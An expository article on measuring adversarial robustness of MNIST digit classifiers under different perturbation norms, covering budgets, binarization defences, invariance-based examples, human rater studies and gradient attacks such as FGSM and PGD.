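# Measuring adversarial robustness on MNIST under the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms

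## MNIST digits, adversarial examples and perturbation norms

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits that people have used for some thirty years to test image classifiers. A classifier that reads these digits almost without error can still fail when someone deliberately alters an image, often so slightly that a person sees the same digit. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving the right label under such changes. Measuring it requires first setting a limit on the size of the change, which can be defined as the number of pixels changed (the L0 norm), the sum of the absolute changes (L1), their Euclidean length (L2), or the largest change to any single pixel (L-infinity). The choice of norm matters because a classifier can resist attacks under one norm and fail badly under another.

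### The images

The digits come from forms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected from Census Bureau employees and high school students. NIST had used the employees' digits for training and the students' digits, which are much harder to read, for testing. LeCun, Cortes and Burges mixed the two groups so that training and test images would be of the same kind. The resulting dataset, MNIST, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. NIST's images were pure black and white. They shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which introduced grey values, and then placed it in a frame of 28 by 28 pixels with its centre of gravity in the middle. Nobody had kept a precise record of the processing, so Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed it in *Cold Case*.

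Yadav and Bottou also found that the test set falls into two halves. High school students wrote the first 5,001 images, and just 48 Census Bureau employees wrote the remaining 4,999, which are much cleaner and contribute little to the total error. (So a researcher who saves time by attacking only the first thousand test images is attacking students' handwriting only.)

Each image is a list of 28 × 28 = 784 numbers. The files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, and work on robustness usually rescales them so that 0 is the black background and 1 is full white ink. Few pixels lie in between. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, found about 82% of MNIST pixels near 0 and 8% near 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that in an average image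 over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or exactly 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. According to *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019), 65 of the 784 pixels are black in all 70,000 images. An attacker can still change these pixels.

Because MNIST images contain almost no grey, rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 undoes most small changes. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.3. A pixel that started at 0.1 can reach 0.4 at most, and rounding returns it to 0. Only pixels that started between 0.2 and 0.8 can end up on the wrong side of 0.5, and those make up 6% of the image, or about 47 pixels. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports a test on an ordinary network with rounding as the only defence. Under the same 0.3 limit, an attack that used the network's weights produced at most 11.4% error.

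Unaltered MNIST digits are easy to classify by current standards. Yadav and Bottou trained a variant of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, and measured an error of 0.82% (±0.2 points). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) got 99.2% accuracy from a network with two convolutional layers and ordinary training. The LeNet-5 variant did slightly worse (1.08% error) on reconstructions of 50,000 test digits that the makers of MNIST had prepared but never distributed, so the familiar figures may slightly overstate accuracy.

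Accuracy on unaltered digits, however, is a very poor indicator of robustness. When Mądry and colleagues changed each pixel of the test images by up to 0.3, in a single step computed from the network's gradients, the same network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4%.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that this definition is hard to work with because a person has to look at each new image to decide whether the classifier is wrong. To avoid needing a human judge, researchers use a narrower definition that allows only limited changes to a test image the classifier already gets right.

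Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for the change. With a budget $\varepsilon$, the altered image $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^{784}.$$

An untargeted attack succeeds if the program gives the digit any wrong label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) studied the harder targeted version, where the attacker must obtain one particular wrong label, such as an 8 for an image of a 3. A robustness score normally requires only untargeted attacks, because it counts every misclassified digit as an error, whichever wrong label the program gave.

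The narrow definition replaces the human judge with the assumption that no change within the budget alters which digit the image shows. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough to turn a 3 into a 5, a classifier that correctly labels the new image a 5 counts as fooled. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 under L-infinity, but how large the budget can be on MNIST before the assumption fails is a separate question.

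The third condition keeps every pixel in the altered image between black and white. This restricts the attacker on MNIST because around nine pixels in ten are already at or near one end of that scale. The attacker can usefully change those pixels in only one direction, by brightening the background or darkening the ink.

A threat model specifies which changes an attacker may make to an image, how those changes are measured, how large they may be, and what the attacker knows about the classifier. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* formally defines the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including the architecture, the training data, the training algorithm with its random choices, and the final weights. A black-box attacker knows the architecture and the training procedure but not the weights. Such an attacker can train a similar network and build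 adversarial examples against it, which may also fool the real classifier. The black-box attack is *interactive* if the attacker can also submit images to the real classifier and see the labels it returns.

Mądry and colleagues trained a network (the Madry model) to resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, then attacked it at that budget with and without access to its weights. Their best white-box attack, which used the weights, reduced its accuracy to 89.3%, while their best attack transferred from other networks reduced it only to 95.4%. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access throughout, even though real attackers rarely have the weights, because earlier work had already shown that attackers can train substitute networks and transfer the results. A defence that depends on keeping the weights secret is therefore unreliable.

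### Four measures of a change

Carlini and Wagner give the general formula for the p-norm of a change:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{784} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p$ to 1 or 2 gives L1 and L2, and letting $p$ grow without limit gives L-infinity. L0 has a definition of its own. Written out, the four are

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|,$$

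$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

None of these norms divides by the number of pixels, so L0, L1 and L2 budgets for a 784-pixel digit do not transfer to a larger image. Every norm except L0 also depends on the pixel scale. Turning one pixel from black to white is an L2 change of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 255 on the file's original scale from 0 to 255.

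Two simple changes show how differently the four behave. In one, the attacker picks 12 black pixels and turns them fully white. In the other, the attacker moves all 784 pixels by 0.1, up or down. (This is always possible, since every pixel has at least 0.1 of room on one side or the other.)

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pixels from 0 to 1 | 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
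| All 784 pixels by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Which change is larger depends on the norm. The L2 norms are close, at √12 = 3.46 for the twelve specks and √784 × 0.1 = 2.8 for the faint change to the whole image. Under L0 the faint change is 65 times the size of the specks, and under L-infinity it is a tenth of their size. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 therefore allows the faint change but not even one speck, while an L0 budget of 12 allows all twelve specks but not the faint change. Most digits would probably remain readable to a human after either change. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity, and they don't choose a best metric among the three they use.

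L0 is not strictly a norm, although Carlini and Wagner, like most people in the field, call it one. A norm has to scale with the change, so halving the change must halve the norm. If the attacker turns the twelve pixels only halfway to white, L1 drops from 12 to 6, L2 from 3.46 to 1.73 and L-infinity from 1 to 0.5, but L0 stays at 12 because twelve pixels are still different. The general formula does not produce L0 either. As $p$ shrinks towards 0, the sum approaches the number of changed pixels, but the outer exponent $1/p$ makes the whole expression go to infinity if more than one pixel has changed.

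L0 measures how many pixels change, but not by how much, so it gives a gradient-based method no slope to follow. The set of changes it permits is also hard to optimise over. Researchers often use L1 instead. The smallest $p$ for which the general formula gives a true norm is 1, and L1 still favours changes concentrated in a few pixels, compared with L2 and L-infinity. For instance, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) trains MNIST networks with both L1 and L-infinity attacks.

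Substituting L1 for L0 is safe in only one direction. No pixel can change by more than 1, so a change to 12 pixels has an L1 size of at most 12. A classifier that withstands every L1 change of size up to 12 therefore also withstands every change to 12 pixels. The reverse doesn't hold, because an L1 budget of 12 also lets the attacker change all 784 pixels by about 0.015 each.

### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

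With a norm and a budget in place, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every permitted change. For $N$ test images,

$$\text{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for all } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,\ x_i+\delta \in [0,1]^{784} \big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Tramèr and colleagues use robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, and average it over the whole distribution of images instead of a finite test set. Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at a budget of zero, and it can only fall or stay level as the budget grows.

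Robustness is hard to measure because the definition covers all allowed $\delta$, and there are far too many to try. An attack instead searches for a single $\delta$ that causes a misclassification. If it finds one, the image counts as a failure. If it finds none, the image may be robust, or the search may have been too weak. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. For an individual image, each attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest change that causes a misclassification (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018, *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*).

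Stronger attacks on the same Madry network lowered the upper bound on its robust accuracy. A single gradient step at a budget of 0.3 left it with 95.6% accuracy. Forty smaller steps left 93.2%, and a hundred steps from each of twenty random starting points left 89.3%. Schott and colleagues quote 88.79% from a later attack. We cannot tell from the attacks alone whether the true figure is 88% or much lower.

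The definition does not depend on what the attacker knows. Black-box and white-box scores at the same budget are both upper bounds on the same quantity, and the black-box bound is usually looser.

A proof works from the other side. For a given image, one tries to show mathematically that no permitted change can alter the correct label, and certified accuracy is the share of test images for which this succeeds. Exact proofs are hard to obtain for neural networks, so proof methods rely on approximations that err on the side of caution, and they may fail on an image that is in fact robust. Certified accuracy is thus a lower bound:

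$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Tramèr and colleagues discuss a network with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at an L-infinity budget of 0.4. For those 87 images in every hundred no future attack within that budget will change the prediction, however clever it is. (The guarantee concerns the label in the test set. Whether a person would still give that label to the altered image is the budget question again.)

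### Adversarial training

The usual way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which means training on images that an attack has altered. Mądry and colleagues express it as one objective with a minimum on the outside and a maximum on the inside:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $S$ for the set of permitted changes, and $L$ for the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's output is. The loss replaces the yes-or-no error because gradients need a smooth function. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change in $S$ that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice the two steps alternate. For each batch of training digits, the algorithm runs an attack against the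 current weights (40 gradient steps of 0.01 from a random start, for the Madry model) and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered digits. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, implies that this adjustment improves the whole objective, provided that the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth enough. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but in their experiments the loss on altered digits still fell steadily. The method needs a large enough network, and the smallest ones they trained assigned every image the same digit. The full-sized network was only slightly less accurate on ordinary digits, at 98.8% against 99.2% for the same architecture under normal training. Because $S$ is part of the objective, the training targets resistance to one norm at one budget only.

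## Setting a budget that leaves the digit recognisable

A robustness score counts every changed prediction as a mistake, which is fair only if the budget is too small to turn one digit into another. A few budgets are standard on MNIST, but some proved too large when researchers showed altered digits to human raters.

### What each norm allows

Under L0, the attacker chooses a few pixels and sets each to any value, so they can draw or erase parts of the digit. Twelve pixels can form a three-by-four bar, enough to bridge a gap in a digit or cut through a thin stroke. Only about 63 pixels in an average image (8% of 784) are close to full white, so adding twelve more makes a visible difference.

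Under L-infinity, the attacker can change every pixel, but none by more than the budget. With a budget of 0.3, the black background can rise to 0.3, a dark grey, and the white ink can fade to 0.7, in any pattern. Often this leaves a grey haze around a digit that is still legible, but the attacker can also shape the haze into the strokes of a different digit. The contrast between ink and background can fall from 1 to 0.4, or to 0.2 with a budget of 0.4. At 0.5, the attacker can turn every test image into the same uniform grey square. A classifier can give that square only one label, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy much above 10% at that budget.

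An L2 budget of 1.5 allows two pixels to be flipped from black to white, nine to be changed by half, 36 by a quarter, or all 784 by about 0.05. Most of these changes are mid-grey smears beside or across the strokes. An L1 budget of 10 allows ten complete flips or 40 pixels changed by a quarter, so it allows many more solid marks.

### The customary budgets

Mądry and colleagues trained their network for an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and later papers kept that number. Schott and colleagues added budgets of 1.5 for L2 and 12 for L0. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) used 10 for L1 and 2 for L2. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* adopted both and kept 0.3 for L-infinity.

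| Norm | Budget | Who used it on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.1 | Tramèr and colleagues, as one of several training budgets |
| L-infinity | 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues; Schott and colleagues; Tramèr and Boneh |
| L-infinity | 0.4 | Zhang and colleagues, for a certified network that Tramèr and colleagues tested |
| L2 | 1.5 | Schott and colleagues |
| L2 | 2 | Tramèr and Boneh |
| L0 | 12 | Schott and colleagues |
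| L1 | 10 | Tramèr and Boneh |

The choice of budget can decide which classifier appears more robust. Schott and colleagues compared the Madry model with Binary ABS, a version of their own classifier, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS). ABS has one generative model per digit and picks the digit whose model accounts best for the image. Binary ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white. At a budget of 0.3, the Madry model kept 88% accuracy and Binary ABS 77%. A budget of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS, because the Madry model's accuracy under attack collapses just beyond the budget it was trained on. Tramèr and colleagues measured the same collapse in a network they trained at 0.3. Under attacks of 0.3, it had nearly the same accuracy as a network they trained at 0.4 (92% and 93%), but under attacks of 0.4 it kept only 7%, while the other kept 90%.

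All these budgets assume pixels from 0 to 1. On the file's scale of 0 to 255, an L-infinity budget of 0.3 becomes 76.5, an L2 budget of 1.5 becomes 382.5 and an L1 budget of 10 becomes 2,550. Some authors show the conversion, as Tramèr and Boneh do when they write their L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, as 4/255. One table caption in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* mistakenly gives the MNIST budget as 16, where the text has 0.3. The 16 is probably left over from the paper's experiments on photographs, where the budget was 16/256.

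Forgetting to rescale the budget for standardised pixels is an error that is harder to notice. Training code often subtracts the mean pixel value from every image and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31 for MNIST. A budget of 0.3 on the original scale is then equivalent to nearly 1. If the budget is left at 0.3 after standardising, the test uses only about 0.09 on the original scale, and the classifier will look far more robust than it is. Standardising also moves the limits for black and white from 0 and 1 to roughly −0.4 and 2.8, so an attack that still clips to the old limits searches the wrong set of images.

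### Rounding defeats most L-infinity changes

Rounding each pixel to black or white, a defence called input binarization, undoes changes within the seemingly large L-infinity budget of 0.3 everywhere except in the few grey pixels at the edges of the strokes. This makes a good L-infinity score on MNIST much less impressive than it looks.

The 11.4% error of the rounding network in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* is close to the Madry model's, but it was measured with only one attack. Schott and colleagues tested a similar network much harder. They trained a convolutional network on rounded images, ran nine L-infinity attacks against it, and counted a digit as misclassified if any of the nine succeeded. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so their gradient attacks ignored the rounding step when computing gradients. At a budget of 0.3, the network had 64% accuracy, compared with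 0% for an ordinary network and 88% for the Madry model. No single attack reduced the rounding network's accuracy below 67%, so part of the gap between 64% and the earlier figure of almost 89% may reflect how hard each team attacked, though the two networks also differed.

The binarized network and the Madry model had the same median adversarial distance, the size of change at which half the digits are misclassified, of 0.34. Adversarial training may lead a network to learn something similar to binarization, since Tramèr and Boneh found threshold filters in the first layer of a network trained against L-infinity attacks.

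Rounding gives no such protection under the other norms, and under L2 it makes matters worse. To flip a black pixel in the rounded image, an attacker only has to raise it to 0.5, which costs half as much as turning it white. An L2 budget of 1.5 therefore buys nine flipped pixels instead of two, and grey pixels come cheaper still. Schott and colleagues exploited this by setting altered pixels to exactly 0.5. Their binarized network kept 3% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5, against 8% for the ordinary network. Under L0, with twelve pixels, it did better than the ordinary network (38% against 19%) but still lost most digits. ABS shows the same exchange on a larger scale: Binary ABS kept 77% at L-infinity 0.3 where plain ABS kept 8%, and 39% at L2 1.5 where plain ABS kept 80%. (Binary ABS also has a small learned correction for each class, so rounding may not account for the whole difference.)

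Combining an L-infinity attack with small changes outside its budget also breaks the defence. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that rotating each digit by 20 degrees before the attack cut the accuracy of both the rounding network and the Madry model to 65%, although rotation alone caused less than 5% error. Flipping five random pixels as well lowered both accuracies below 50%.

### Changes that turn one digit into another

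Rounding can also make a classifier ignore changes that matter. If someone adds the missing strokes of a 4 to a 1 in a grey of 0.49, a person can see the 4, but rounding removes the added strokes, so the classifier receives the same input as for the original 1. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) constructed pairs of images, a 1 and a 4, that become identical after rounding.

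They call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. The usual kind fools a classifier that is too sensitive, because the prediction changes while the digit stays the same. Here the digit changes and the prediction stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues give a version with a budget. Let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the label that people give to image $x$, with the symbol $\bot$ for an image that nobody can read as a digit. Starting from an image $x$ that the classifier $f$ gets right, $x^*$ is an invariance-based adversarial example if

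$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \bot, \qquad \|x^*-x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The third condition requires the result to be a legible digit of another class, which excludes images that are merely ruined. The last condition, the budget, excludes trivial cases. Without it, an attacker who starts from an 8 could submit an unrelated test digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8.

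A budget is too large for an image, whatever the classifier, if a perturbation within it changes the label people give the image. A classifier that keeps its original answer on the perturbed image is then scored as correct when it is wrong.

Resistance to ordinary attacks does not protect a classifier from invariance-based ones. A classifier that labels every image a 3 withstands every ordinary attack on a 3 and fails every invariance-based one. Jacobsen and colleagues give a subtler example using an artificial task, in which a classifier must decide which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.3. Their classifier computes a point's length from 490 coordinates and ignores the other ten, yet it is almost 100% accurate on ordinary test points. In an ordinary attack, the attacker takes a point on the outer sphere and shifts some of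 its length into the ten ignored coordinates. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now assigns it to the inner one. In an invariance-based attack, the attacker takes a point on the inner sphere and enlarges only the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier's answer doesn't change. Ordinary attacks fail on every inner point and invariance-based attacks fail on every outer point, so a researcher who runs only one kind will miss the classifier's failures on one of the spheres.

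### Making the altered digits

To estimate how much a digit can change before its label does, Tramèr and colleagues approximated the smallest change that gives a test image a new label. Their methods, including the one for L0, used real digits to find such changes.

1. Take all training images of other digits. Rotate them by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. None of this should alter which digit they show.
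2. Pick the transformed image that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Suppose that it is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the scale, and group the marked pixels into patches.
4. Try every combination of patches on the 8. Three patches give eight candidates. Some still show an 8, and some contain changes that the 3 doesn't need.
5. Score the candidates with a generative model of digits, which estimates how likely each image is for its new class, and use the scores to choose among them.

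Steps 3 to 5 halve the number of altered pixels on average. The method is slow, taking minutes per image, and works only because MNIST digits are simple enough to compare pixel by pixel.

The L-infinity version needs no patches because the budget applies to each pixel separately. The researchers choose a plausible target digit (a 1 always becomes a 7 or a 4), find a well-aligned example of it, and move every pixel of the original towards that example as far as the budget allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

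### What people saw

Forty raters then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of raters agreed on a label other than the original. All raters gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

| Norm and budget | Label changed, automated attack | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, median 25 pixels | 55% | – |
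| L-infinity 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The published percentages for the automated attack are inconsistent. For L0, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 out of 100. Jacobsen and colleagues, an overlapping team that appears to describe the same study, give 48, 34 and 18 in their text, which adds up to 100, but their table gives 55% for changed labels. For L-infinity 0.3, their text gives 14 changed labels and their table 21%. Both papers later sort images by the most common answer instead of the 70% rule, so the larger figures may come from that looser count. Neither paper explains the difference.

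An L-infinity budget of 0.3 is already a problem, because an automatic procedure that its inventors call simple and unoptimised changes the digit in 14% to 21% of images, and a person with an editor does so in 26%. A budget of 0.4 is plainly too large, since the procedure changes the digit in 37% of images and a person does so in 88%. The procedure misses many changes that the budget allows, so its percentages are lower bounds on the share of digits that an attacker could change.

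The L0 result is much weaker evidence about the customary budget. Successful examples changed 25.9 pixels on average, with a median of 25, about twice the twelve pixels that Schott and colleagues allow. In the opening illustration by Tramèr and colleagues, turning a 3 into a 5 took 20 pixels. Twelve pixels may therefore be safe for most digits, although nobody in this study searched under that limit. The study also left out L1 and L2, but the L0 results give a rough bound. The L0 method alters only pixels that differ by more than half the scale, so 25 changes amount to more than 2.5 in L2 and 12.5 in L1. The typical altered digit is thus outside the L2 budgets of 1.5 and 2 and the L1 budget of 10. This is only weak evidence that those budgets are safe, because a method that minimised L2 directly might find smaller changes.

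### Robust classifiers on the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues ran the network with a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4 on all 100 of their automated images at that budget. It gave 96% of them their original test label, broadly in line with its certificate. But its labels matched the raters' labels on 63% of these images (the paper's introduction has 60%) and on 12% of the hand-made ones.

The raters changed their label on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones. A classifier that never changed its answer would agree with them on 63% and 12%, which are exactly the figures observed for the network. The network was therefore not guessing, although the authors call 12% no better than chance. The proof is correct and the network does what it guarantees, but the guarantee covers images on which the original label has become wrong.

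If a person can turn 26% of digits into other digits within 0.3, a classifier that always agreed with people would have a robust accuracy of at most 74% at that budget. The Madry model's 88% or 89% is above that limit. The 26% comes from only fifty images, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 40%, but even 16% would put the limit at 84%. At 0.4 the limit would be 12%, compared with a certified robust accuracy of 87%.

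For six other classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues report accuracy under ordinary attacks, judged by the original labels ("robust" in the table below), and agreement with people on the altered digits whose label had changed ("agrees"). The sparse classifier, by Bafna and colleagues, uses a Fourier transform to resist L0 attacks. An asterisk marks altered digits outside the budget or norm the classifier was designed for.

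| Classifier | L0, 25 pixels: robust / agrees | L-infinity 0.3: robust / agrees | L-infinity 0.4: robust / agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% / 80% | 0% / 33% | 0% / 51% |
| Sparse (for L0) | 45% / 38% | 8% / 19%* | 0% / 27%* |
| Binary ABS | 63% / 47% | 77% / 0% | 60% / 8% |
| ABS | 43% / 58% | 8% / 14% | 0% / 18% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity 0.3 | 0% / 56%* | 92% / 0% | 7% / 16%* |
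| Adversarial training, L2 2 | 40% / 27%* | 1% / 5%* | 0% / 19%* |

Under L-infinity 0.3, the two most robust classifiers agree with people on none of the changed digits. At 0.4, Binary ABS has the best robust accuracy of the six and agrees with people on 8%. Agreement is mostly higher at 0.4 than at 0.3 because a larger change is more likely to move a classifier's prediction as well. In the L0 columns, robustness and low agreement go together less consistently. The network trained against L2 attacks has the lowest agreement although Binary ABS is more robust, and the network trained against L-infinity attacks loses agreement without gaining any L0 robustness.

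Two things weaken the comparison with the undefended network. The agreement figures at 0.3 are based on only about 21 images, so the gap between 33% and 14% is about four images. The undefended network also differed between papers. Jacobsen and colleagues' network agreed with people on 54% of the changed L0 digits and none of the L-infinity ones, no better than ABS or the network trained against L-infinity attacks. The later paper used a ResNet-18, a deeper standard architecture, which agreed on 80% and 33%. How much agreement with people a robust network appears to lose therefore depends on which undefended network it is compared with.

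Tramèr and colleagues avoided that difficulty with a controlled experiment. They trained networks with the Madry architecture, varying only the training budget, from 0 to 0.4 under L-infinity and from 0 to 15 under L1 (as a stand-in for L0). Networks trained with larger budgets were more robust to ordinary attacks but agreed less often with people about the changed digits. The loss of agreement extended to changes larger than the training budget, although the robustness did not. A network trained at 0.2 kept only 6% accuracy under ordinary attacks of 0.3, yet it did worse than an undefended network on invariance-based examples of 0.3 and above. Even training budgets below 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat. A smaller budget therefore keeps the test labels valid, but it does not entirely prevent a network from learning to ignore changes that matter.

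### Why no single budget fits

Part of the trouble is that one number has to serve every digit. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits much easier to convert into each other than others, and warned that a consistent radius for the whole dataset may be hard to set. Write $\varepsilon^*(x)$ for the size of the smallest change that turns $x$ into a legible digit of another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

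To preserve every label, a budget must stay below the smallest $\varepsilon^*(x)$ in the test set, so it is stricter than necessary for all other images.

Choosing a separate budget for each image would not be enough either. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with human judgement if every image with the same label as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any image with a different label. No norm on pixels is close to aligned. In their example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. Shifting the same 3 sideways by one pixel changes roughly two pixels in every row that the digit crosses, or about 40 in all, but leaves it a 3, so under L0 the 5 is closer to the original than the shifted 3 is.

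So no budget works well for that image. A budget of fewer than 20 pixels excludes both the 5 and the shifted 3, so the classifier can misclassify the shifted 3 without affecting its score. With a budget of 40 pixels or more, full robustness requires labelling both images as 3, which is wrong for the 5. In general, whenever a distance is misaligned at $x$, a budget up to $\varepsilon^*(x)$ can leave the classifier too sensitive, and a larger budget forces it to be too insensitive.

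A better distance would solve this, but the paper proves (Lemma 4) that constructing a perfectly aligned one is as hard as classifying the images perfectly. Given an aligned distance and one labelled example of each digit, any new image is closer to the example with the same label than to the other nine, so the nearest example always gives the correct label. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 if two images get the same label and 1 if they do not.

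The lemma concerns only perfect alignment, so some distance might still be good enough for practical testing. A small norm budget can also still be useful, because a changed prediction within a budget below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ is a genuine error. Such a budget does not test the classifier on the many harmless changes that lie further out.

### How a classifier can be too robust and still accurate

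A network can ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still classify 99% of the test set correctly. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how clean MNIST is. A network can fit the training set at an excessive budget only if no two training images of different digits lie within that budget of each other. MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly binary, so images like the altered ones hardly occur, however many digits one collects in the same way.

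The network also needs a feature to rely on that large changes can't disturb. One example is the number of pixels above 0.5, which an L-infinity change of 0.4 barely affects. In MNIST this count is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, though the two presumably have little to do with each other among digits in general.

An artificial task shows how a classifier can have high robust accuracy under a budget large enough to change the true label. The true label $z$ is +1 or −1. The first feature, $x_1 = z/2$, determines the label, and changing it by more than 0.5 can reverse the label. The second feature, $x_2$, is also +1 or −1. It is almost unrelated to $z$ in general, but in the cleaned dataset it equals $z$ with probability at least $1-\alpha/2$ for some small $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a classifier that uses only $x_2$ is right on at least 95% of the cleaned data. It keeps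 that accuracy against every L-infinity change of up to 0.99, because no such change can reverse the sign of $x_2$. But an attacker with the same budget can reverse $x_1$, and with it the true label, for every input, so the classifier's agreement with the true label can fall to zero while its robust accuracy remains at least 95%.

A designer who knows that $x_2$ is irrelevant in this example can randomise it in the training data, which forces the classifier to use $x_1$. Similarly, small rotations and shifts don't change a digit's label, so Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts the digit slightly and then adds an L-infinity change. For each training digit, they drew ten random rotations and shifts, ran 40 attack steps on each and kept the strongest result. Large budgets became harder to learn, which is expected if the task now includes images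 that people would label differently. From 0.25 upwards, training converged only if they started at 0.2 and raised the budget in steps. On digits changed with a budget of 0.4, the resulting networks agreed with people more often than networks trained without rotations and shifts, but those trained against large L-infinity changes still agreed less often than an undefended network.

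## Attacking a digit classifier under each norm

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and stronger attacks give tighter bounds. Each norm allows a different set of changes to the image, so each needs its own search method. Most methods follow the classifier's gradients, but some use only the labels it returns. On the Madry model, the two kinds of attack give similar accuracies under L-infinity but differ by about fifty percentage points under L2.

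Some attacks raise the classifier's loss as far as possible within a fixed budget, while others look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. One run of the second kind estimates robust accuracy at every budget, because the classifier is robust on an image at a given budget exactly when the smallest adversarial change to that image is larger than the budget.

### L-infinity: following the sign of the gradient

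The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters the whole image in one step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Taking the sign throws away how much each pixel matters. Under L-infinity this costs nothing, since the budget applies to each pixel separately and moving one pixel less does not free any budget for another. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, FGSM would find the worst permitted change exactly. (The attacker then clips every pixel to the range from 0 to 1.)

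A network's loss is not linear over distances as large as 0.3, so the gradient at the original digit soon becomes a poor guide. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each one:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
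3. Clip every pixel to within ε of its original value, and then to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the clipping in step 3,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Mądry and colleagues used forty steps of 0.01, which is enough to move a black or white pixel across its whole permitted range at a budget of 0.3. The step size still has to be chosen carefully. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, tried six sizes between ε and ε/75 on several networks and chose ε/10 for L-infinity and ε/4 for L2.

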